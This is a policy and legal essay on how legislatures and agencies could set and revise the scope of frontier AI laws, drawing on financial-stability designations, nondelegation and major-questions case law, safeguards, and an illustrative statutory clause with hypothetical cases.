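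The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let a new Financial Stability Oversight Council place nonbank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Council may designate a company if its financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the treasury secretary, who chairs it, must vote for a designation. The company is entitled to notice, a hearing and written reasons, and can challenge the decision in court. The Council must review each designation every year.

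In 2012 the Council adopted a three-stage process that began with a simple filter of the kind that defenders of compute thresholds recommend. The filter selected companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other tests, such as having $20 billion in debt. The Council then reviewed the information already available about those companies, and finally studied the likely candidates in depth. Through this process it designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in December 2014, 17 months after moving MetLife to the final stage.

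MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal district court set its designation aside. The Council's guidance said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but for MetLife it assumed distress and assessed the consequences. The court held that the Council could not abandon its guidance without admitting and explaining the change. It also faulted the Council for not showing that the projected losses would seriously damage the wider economy, and for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018.

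The Council released the other three companies after its own reviews, and by October 2018 none of the four was still designated. It released GE Capital because the company had sold businesses, cut its assets by more than half and come to rely less on short-term borrowing. A company that shrinks to escape supervision becomes less of a danger to the financial system, but an AI developer that stays below a compute threshold may still build a dangerous model.

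In 2019 the Council changed its guidance to say that it would first try to address risky activities across the industry, and would designate a company only after weighing costs against benefits and considering how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. In 2023 it removed these preconditions. The Council's willingness to designate companies changed considerably, even though the test in the statute stayed the same.

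### What carries over to AI

The history of MTOPS shows why officials should be able to update the measure behind a threshold as well as the number. The EU partly allows this, because the European Commission can add benchmarks to its compute threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, changing either the number or the measure requires a new law. The notification system of the 1990s is also worth copying. A developer could report a model that falls somewhat below the main threshold, and officials would then have a short period to bring it into scope.

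The Council's procedure suits companies better than models. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 4.7 in the 17 months that MetLife's review took. In that time a developer may replace the model under review several times, but the company will usually still exist. The procedure would so work best with a law that covers developers as a whole, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. But officials would have less information than the Council did, because large financial companies publish audited accounts and there is no equivalent for the dangers of AI research.

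Temporary scheduling would let a regulator act faster on a single model. Suppose a regulator finds that company B's efficiently trained model can break into well-defended networks. The regulator could issue a temporary order bringing the model into scope for a year while it gathered evidence and heard B's objections. If it didn't complete the full procedure in that time, the order would lapse. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a designation lasts until the Commission changes it.

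A drug order can name a molecule, which stays the same however people use it, and any competent laboratory can test a seized powder for it. A regulator can also name an AI model, but its developer may update it the following week, and its measured ability depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently with two harnesses. An order based on capability would have to specify the harness, the number of attempts and the token budget, and say which later versions of the model it covered.

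A class-wide rule is even harder to apply to AI. Fentanyl's variants share a visible structure, so a chemist can identify one without knowing who made it. But a student model distilled from a teacher model the law covers may share none of the teacher's parameters, and inspecting its weights may not reveal where its abilities came from. The regulator would need the developer's training records, or would have to judge whether the two models' capabilities are "similar", as New York's abandoned distillation clause required. The word "similar" would cause the same trouble as in drug law, although the consequences would be milder if the regulator had to notify a developer before any duties began.

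Drug and chip makers redesign their products largely to fall outside the law, so broadening a legal definition can make some of that work pointless. It will do little to slow AI developers' search for cheaper training methods, which they would pursue even without regulation.

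## Limits on the power to redefine scope

An agency that can change a law's scope can keep that scope up to date, but it could also use the power to punish a company, protect one, or stop regulating without admitting it. American courts limit how much of this power a legislature may give an agency, and the statute that grants the power can set further limits.

### What Congress may hand over

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and under the *nondelegation doctrine* Congress may not pass that power on. But Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a statute if the statute gives the agency an *intelligible principle* to follow. According to the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), Congress must make clear what general policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends. Courts and the public must also be able to tell whether the agency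 has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance for a decision that could affect the whole national economy than for the definition of a narrow technical term.

The case closely resembles the problem with AI thresholds. Telecommunications companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress described these services, without listing them, as "an evolving level" of service that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must redefine periodically as technology advances. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that this let the FCC redefine the programme as it saw fit.

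The Court disagreed, by six votes to three. The FCC could change which services it subsidised, but the criteria stayed the same. A service had to be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that if Congress had specified a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. A threshold of 10^26 operations could also become obsolete. By the Court's reasoning, Congress could probably let an agency replace it, provided the statute said which danger the threshold was meant to address and what kind of model the agency could cover.

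The statute would not need a numerical limit. Consumers' Research wanted a fixed limit on how much money the FCC could collect, but the majority pointed out that a limit of $5 trillion would meet that demand without restraining the FCC. Similarly, an AI statute that let an agency choose any threshold between 10^20 and 10^30 operations would set numerical limits without restraining the agency.

The challengers also disputed the wording of the criteria. Under the statute, the FCC "shall consider" them, which the challengers took to mean that it could consider them and then ignore them. The Court read them as conditions that every service has to meet, but a legislature could avoid the dispute by letting an agency act "only if" the criteria are met. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must take five factors into account. That wording does little harm while the department can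 only make recommendations, but it would be a weak limit if the department had the power to decide.

A stricter nondelegation doctrine seems less likely than it did a few years ago. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In 2019 four justices signalled support for reviving it, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. In the view of Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the Court is losing interest, probably because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. In June 2026 the Court declined to hear a challenge to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) trading scheme for refrigerants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power (Correct)* (2026). That refusal fits the blog's view, though it does not decide the legal question.

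These rules bind Congress, and each state has its own version. California's courts ask whether the legislature resolved the fundamental policy questions itself and gave the agency adequate direction. The yearly updates in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have passed that test, so the power to make them was removed from the bill more for political reasons than constitutional ones.

### Major questions after the tariff case

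A second doctrine, the *major questions doctrine*, concerns how courts read statutes. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) summarises it as requiring Congress to speak clearly if it wants to delegate decisions of vast economic or political significance. Deciding which AI companies need a licence could easily be such a decision.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical statute that sets up licences for frontier models and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) define and update the "technical conditions" that bring a model into scope. BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after developers find a way to reach the same abilities with little compute. A court that distrusts regulation might hold that Congress never clearly authorised a wider scheme with less objective criteria, even though Congress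 told BIS to keep the definition up to date.

That analysis predates the most important recent ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). On 20 February, the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let the president impose tariffs. Six justices agreed on the result. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine, while the others found that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

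Lawyers disagree about what this means for the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) calls it more tenuous, while May and Myers (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, call it reinvigorated. The doctrine probably has more support than the three votes suggest, because some of the dissenters had joined earlier decisions that applied it, and the main dissent argued for an exception in foreign affairs. A rule about which American developers must publish safety plans would be hard to fit within that exception.

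An agency would therefore be unwise to base a definition on an old statute written for another purpose. Biden's executive order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that does not mention AI models. A new statute could name the measures the agency may use, such as training compute, capability tests and distillation from a covered model. Chief Justice Roberts observed in *Learning Resources* that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it does so explicitly, caps their size and duration, and requires certain procedures first. An AI statute could likewise make the delegation explicit, limit it, and require certain procedures before the agency acts.

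### An express power to define

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what such a statute means, though they may still find the agency's reading persuasive.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a dispute about electric motors that shows the difference. A federal statute told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won.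 Today a court would choose whichever of the two definitions it thought fitted the statute better.

The term "frontier model" would invite the same dispute. If a statute covered "the most capable models" without defining the phrase, one developer could argue that it meant the best three, and a judge would have to decide. If the statute instead covered "models that meet the conditions the agency sets by rule under this section", the judge would mainly have to decide whether the agency had stayed within that section. *Loper Bright* expressly accepts such laws, recognising in a passage that the blog Notice & Comment quotes that some statutes "expressly delegate" to an agency the authority to give meaning to a term. According to the blog, the cases cited in that passage give less guidance than lawyers had hoped, so the limits of this exception remain unclear.

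Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* warned that courts would now play "a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI development. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, she somewhat overstated the danger, because Congress can avoid much of it through careful drafting. But Congress must also give the agency broad enough power. SB 1047 would have let California's agency change only the number of operations in the compute threshold. A federal agency with similar power could not safely switch to a capability test once compute no longer identified the right systems.

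Courts still tend to defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as whether a model broke into a test network. But whether a model is "highly capable" is partly a question about what those words mean. A definition that depends on test results therefore gives the agency a stronger position in court, as long as its tests are sound.

### The time a federal rule takes

A federal agency normally has to change a definition through *notice-and-comment rulemaking*. It publishes a proposal, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that getting from the proposal to the final rule takes several months to several years. The White House also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

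Suppose the whole process takes 18 months. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 5.2 in that time. If Congress required the agency to finish in 120 days, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.4.

An agency can skip the comment period or the final delay for "good cause", such as when the usual procedure would be impracticable or against the public interest. BIS waived the usual 30-day delay for its October 2023 rule on AI chips. But courts interpret the exception narrowly, and an agency that used it for a routine yearly update would probably lose in court. It would have a much better reason if it learned that a model already on sale could break into power companies' networks. Congress can also write a shorter procedure or a deadline into the statute. Either Congress or the White House can waive the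 White House review.

A decision about one named model is usually not a rule, so it doesn't require public comment. But the developer has a stronger right to be heard, because the decision applies only to its model.

### Fair notice

The Constitution also bars the government from punishing people without fair notice of what the law requires. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency findings against two broadcasters because the commission had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired. A developer could likewise object to a fine for training a model last year without precautions that an agency first required this year.

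Under a general test such as "similar in capability to the most advanced models", a developer may not know whether its model is covered, just as chemists could not always tell which drugs were "substantially similar" to illegal ones. An individual designation avoids this problem, because the agency writes to the developer, names the model and says when the duties begin. The agency can therefore use a fairly flexible test to decide which models to designate, but it has to find them first.

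### Safeguards and their cost in time

A statute could meet constitutional requirements and still let an agency act on poor evidence or mistakenly keep a model in scope for years. The table lists safeguards against such errors and abuses. The times it gives are rough estimates and depend on how the legislature writes each provision.

| Safeguard | Error or abuse it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
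| Statutory purpose and listed criteria | Use of the power for other ends, such as punishing a critic | None, until a new kind of danger requires a new law |
| Default number, with a band for changes | A gap in coverage if the agency does nothing; extreme changes if it acts | None inside the band; a new law outside it |
| Published evidence and reasons | Changes based on guesswork or private lobbying | Weeks |
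| Independent technical advice | Technical mistakes and reliance on the companies' own experts | About a month, if the advisers have a deadline |
| Temporary designation that lapses | Dangerous delay at first, and forgotten designations later | Saves months, but needs a second decision |
| Rebuttal and appeal | Heavy duties for harmless models | None if duties continue during the appeal; otherwise months or years |
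| Lead time for developers | Duties that nobody could have prepared for | The whole lead time |
| Legislative review | A definition that legislators would reject | Two or three months if the change has to wait |
| Power to obtain data | Thresholds based on unverified claims | Saves time unless a company resists in court |

The statute has to state whether its purpose is to address a fixed danger or to cover the most advanced models, because the first calls for lowering the threshold over time and the second for raising it. If the stated purpose is only "public safety", the agency can justify a change in either direction, and courts will have little to judge that change against.

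A band can also go out of date. Suppose an agency may move a default threshold of 10^26 operations anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that first requires 10^26 operations will require fewer than 10^25 in about two years, and the agency will be unable to lower the threshold far enough to cover it. A wider band would last longer but restrain the agency less. The legislature could require the agency to warn it when the appropriate threshold is likely to fall outside the band within a year, so that debate could at least start in time.

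Published reasons constrain officials only if someone can act on them. The reports to Congress on computer export controls were often poor, and the new limits took effect anyway. A federal court, by contrast, can set aside a rule if the agency failed to explain it. Publication also helps later officials see which assumptions have proved wrong.

The law allows an agency to take advice from almost anyone. In *Consumers' Research*, a company owned by an association of carriers calculated the figures that determine what carriers pay into the fund. The Court accepted this because the FCC made the final decision, no matter how readily it agreed with the company. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that courts are now applying the ruling to the federal horse-racing statute, which relies on a private body to draft rules. For AI, Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's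 Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult the private sector, develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. That would put the technical work inside government, though the centre would still need a way to check what companies told it.

Temporary designation is modeled on drug scheduling, where an emergency order applies while the full procedure is completed. Similarly, an emergency regulation in California generally expires after 180 days unless the agency renews it or completes the normal process. The expiry date matters because officials otherwise rarely have a reason to reopen an old decision that causes them no trouble.

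It is safer to keep a developer's duties in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends them. If the duties stopped during every appeal, every developer would appeal. MetLife waited 15 months for a ruling on its designation, and an AI model could be obsolete by then. Challenges to a general rule can come very late. In *Corner Post* (2024), one of the cases in May and Myers' collection, the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit on suing over a federal rule starts only when the rule injures the company that sues. So a start-up founded in 2034 could challenge a definition from 2027. Congress could set a short deadline for such challenges in the statute, as it has in some environmental laws.

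Lead time can create a loophole. If a lower threshold applies only to training runs that start at least 90 days after the agency announces it, developers will hurry to start runs before the 90 days are up. A law can limit this by giving lead time for expensive duties, such as an outside audit, but not for a simple notification or for protecting the model against theft.

Congress could not copy the EU's legislative review, in which either Parliament or the Council can block a change. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot veto an executive decision. To block one, both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who will usually veto it if it overturns his own administration's rule. Congress can still require a wait of 60 or 90 days before a new definition takes effect, which gives it time to hold hearings and pass a law if opposition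 is strong enough.

The power to obtain data may be the least burdensome of these safeguards. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise, but Ziosi and colleagues stress that government bodies need to verify what the companies claim. Verification matters for scope too, because an agency that cannot see training records has to set its threshold from press statements and outside estimates. Companies would need a guarantee that the agency would keep their trade secrets confidential, with penalties for leaks, because the leading developers' compute figures would be very valuable to their rivals.

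### An illustrative clause

The clause below illustrates how these safeguards could fit together. No legislature has proposed it, and its numbers are examples.

1. *Purpose.* The agency may use this section only to cover models that could materially contribute to a catastrophic risk, and to release models that could not.
2. *Default and band.* The Act covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency may by rule choose another number between 10^25 and 10^27.
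3. *Temporary designation.* The agency may designate a model below the number only if tests show that it can break into a defended computer network, guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, or evade its developer's control. A designation takes effect seven days after the agency notifies the developer. It lapses after 180 days unless the agency hears the developer and confirms it.
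4. *Release and appeal.* The agency must release a covered model if the developer shows that it has none of these abilities, and must decide within 60 days of receiving the evidence. A release ends if the developer changes the model in a way that could give it one of them. The developer may appeal any decision to a court, but its duties continue unless the court suspends them.
5. *Advice and reasons.* Independent advisers have 30 days to comment on a new number or on the confirmation of a designation. The agency must publish their advice, its own reasons and the pass mark for each test. It may keep the test tasks secret.
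6. *Information.* The agency may demand training records, test results and access for testing from any developer that it reasonably believes has a model within the Act's purpose.
7. *Yearly review.* The agency must decide every year whether to change the number, and explain its decision. A new number takes effect 90 days after the agency sends it to the legislature.

The first case is a cheap model that is good at hacking, the distilled student from the earlier example. Training it took 5 × 10^24 operations and cost about $3.5 million. Lowering the compute threshold to the bottom of the band would still not cover this model, because it was trained with less compute than that.

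On 1 March 2028, a university laboratory reports that the student model has broken into a simulated company network. The agency demands access and runs its own test of ten attempts. The model succeeds three times, above the published threshold of two. The agency notifies the developer on 17 March, and the designation takes effect on 24 March, about three weeks after the first report. The developer must then secure the model, report incidents and meet the Act's other duties. It has until 20 September to persuade the agency that the test was unfair or the result was a fluke.

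The pass mark affects how often the agency gets this wrong. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but about a 9% chance of two or more. A model that succeeds in 40% of attempts has a 95% chance of at least two successes. Requiring a second success therefore removes most lucky results and misses few strong models. An agency more worried about rare successes could choose a pass mark of one, but would have to defend that choice in public.

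The clause has limits in this case. If the developer has already published the weights, the agency cannot recall the copies. If a hundred other companies distil similar student models, the agency will have to test and designate them one at a time. The legislature would then need to write a rule for distilled models, using evidence that the yearly reviews should provide.

A video generator that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would be a large but harmless model. The Act would cover it from the start because its training compute is above the default number. Suppose its developer finishes training on 1 June 2028 and immediately applies for release, showing that the model produces only video and cannot write or run software. The agency has until 31 July to decide. It can check these facts quickly, so it should have no trouble granting the release. The release ends if the developer later turns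 the system into an agent that operates a computer.

Raising the threshold to 10^27 would also have released the video generator from the law, but along with every language model between the old and new thresholds. Releasing systems individually is more precise, and the workload seems manageable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 34 models will cross 10^26 operations in 2028. If all their developers applied and each case took the full 60 days, the agency would have five or six cases open at a time.

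A document summariser of the same size would be much harder to release from the law. Because it works with text, its developer would have to show that it could not help a novice make a biological weapon, and existing tests can't reliably show that. The agency would probably have to refuse, even if it thought the model harmless. The clause makes it easy to release models that plainly lack the dangerous abilities, but decisions about general language models can be only as accurate as the tests.

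### How the power could go wrong

Large companies may try to capture the agency. They could press for a high threshold that exempts their own models, or for duties that smaller rivals can't afford. The companies already have much of the expertise, and people move between them and the bodies that study or regulate them. The report by Ziosi and colleagues on implementing SB 53 lists one author who has since joined Anthropic, another who now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves influenced the report, but they show how few independent experts there are.

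Constitutional law offers some protection. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form". But companies may lawfully advise an agency, even if it always agrees with them. A statute could require advisers to disclose their financial interests, exclude them from decisions about their recent employers, and make the agency disclose its meetings with companies. It could also fund salaries high enough to keep technical staff. Leaving the definition to legislators would not prevent industry influence, since industry opposition also helped to weaken SB 53.

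Investors, by contrast, worry that a model outside the law when a company raises money for it could be covered a year later. The band partly addresses this worry. Under the illustrative clause, a start-up planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows that the agency could bring it into scope and can budget for that, while one planning a run of 5 × 10^24 knows that only a dangerous test result would bring it into scope. Putting the number in a statute would not fully protect investors either, since New York rewrote its definition within months of enacting it. Still, changing the number every year for small reasons would impose real costs, and a legislature could reasonably bar the agency from changing it unless the evidence justified a substantial change.

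Security can justify some secrecy, but agencies may claim too much of it. Executive Order 14409 keeps the whole benchmark classified, including the level at which a model qualifies, while the illustrative clause keeps only the tasks secret. A developer that wants to contest a decision also needs to see the evidence against it. A 2014 federal appeals court ruling is a useful precedent. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, and the court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Judges can examine the classified evidence in private.

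Emergency powers deserve particular suspicion. Roberts' opinion in *Learning Resources* quotes an earlier justice's warning that such powers "tend to kindle emergencies". A designation that lapses after 180 days limits the damage from a false alarm, but only if the agency can't issue a new one on the same evidence. The illustrative clause doesn't forbid this, but a real statute should.

An agency could also narrow the scope because the president wants it to. May and Myers report that the Supreme Court has dismantled the rules that protected the heads of independent federal agencies from dismissal, except at the Federal Reserve. Congress can therefore no longer rely on an independent commission to resist the president. The president would not control a state agency, but a governor could put similar pressure on it.

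Courts can limit this power somewhat. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. In 2007 it ruled that the EPA could not refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from cars for reasons unrelated to the statute. But someone has to bring the case. A company that an agency wrongly covers has an obvious injury and a good reason to sue. When an agency wrongly exempts a dangerous model, everyone may be at risk, but no one may be able to show an injury until after the disaster.

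The statute therefore needs stronger safeguards against narrowing the scope than against expanding it. Under the illustrative clause, the agency cannot raise the threshold above 10^27, and it must explain its decision every year, even if it changes nothing, and publish its reasons for each release. A legislature could also let states or outside researchers petition the agency to designate a model, set a deadline for the agency's answer, and let the petitioners go to court if it refuses. None of these measures would force a hostile agency to look hard for dangerous models below the threshold.

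### Leaving the number to legislators

Some people would solve these problems by giving no agency the power to redefine scope, and they have a serious argument. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations changes who has to pay for safety work and whom the state can punish, and if legislators make that choice, voters can remove them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented in *Consumers' Research*, called the FCC's power to collect money a "blank check", according to SCOTUSblog. In an earlier dissent, he argued that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. Under that standard, an agency could set an AI threshold only if that choice counted as a detail.

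Setting a compute threshold is partly a policy decision and partly a technical detail. Deciding to regulate models that could help kill more than 50 people is policy. Estimating how much compute such a model takes this year is closer to detail, and legislators have no special ability to do it. But the evidence is rarely good enough to settle the number, so whoever chooses it also decides how much risk to accept and how many harmless models to burden.

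A legislature has to find time and a majority for every update. It can act quickly when legislators agree, but companies that benefit from the old number need only delay the bill. Nobody in California, New York or Illinois has had to defend keeping the 10^26 figure, because keeping it requires no decision.

A guaranteed vote would answer much of the objection while reducing the delay. The agency would recommend a number each year, and the legislature would have to accept or reject it, without amending it, by a fixed date. Congress has used a similar procedure for trade agreements. Legislators would still decide, and would have to do so publicly. But a legislature can usually change its own procedures, so a determined majority could cancel the vote.

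An agency's freedom to change a law's scope should also depend on what the law does to the developers it covers. If they only have to notify the state, protect their models from theft and report incidents, a mistake does little harm, and the agency can reasonably move the threshold by itself. If they also face shutdown orders or limits on their research, as California's November 2026 plan proposes, legislators have a much stronger claim to decide who is covered. A law could let the agency decide who has the lighter duties but require a legislative vote before anyone new takes on the heavier ones. It could also allow temporary designation of models when waiting for a vote would be unsafe.
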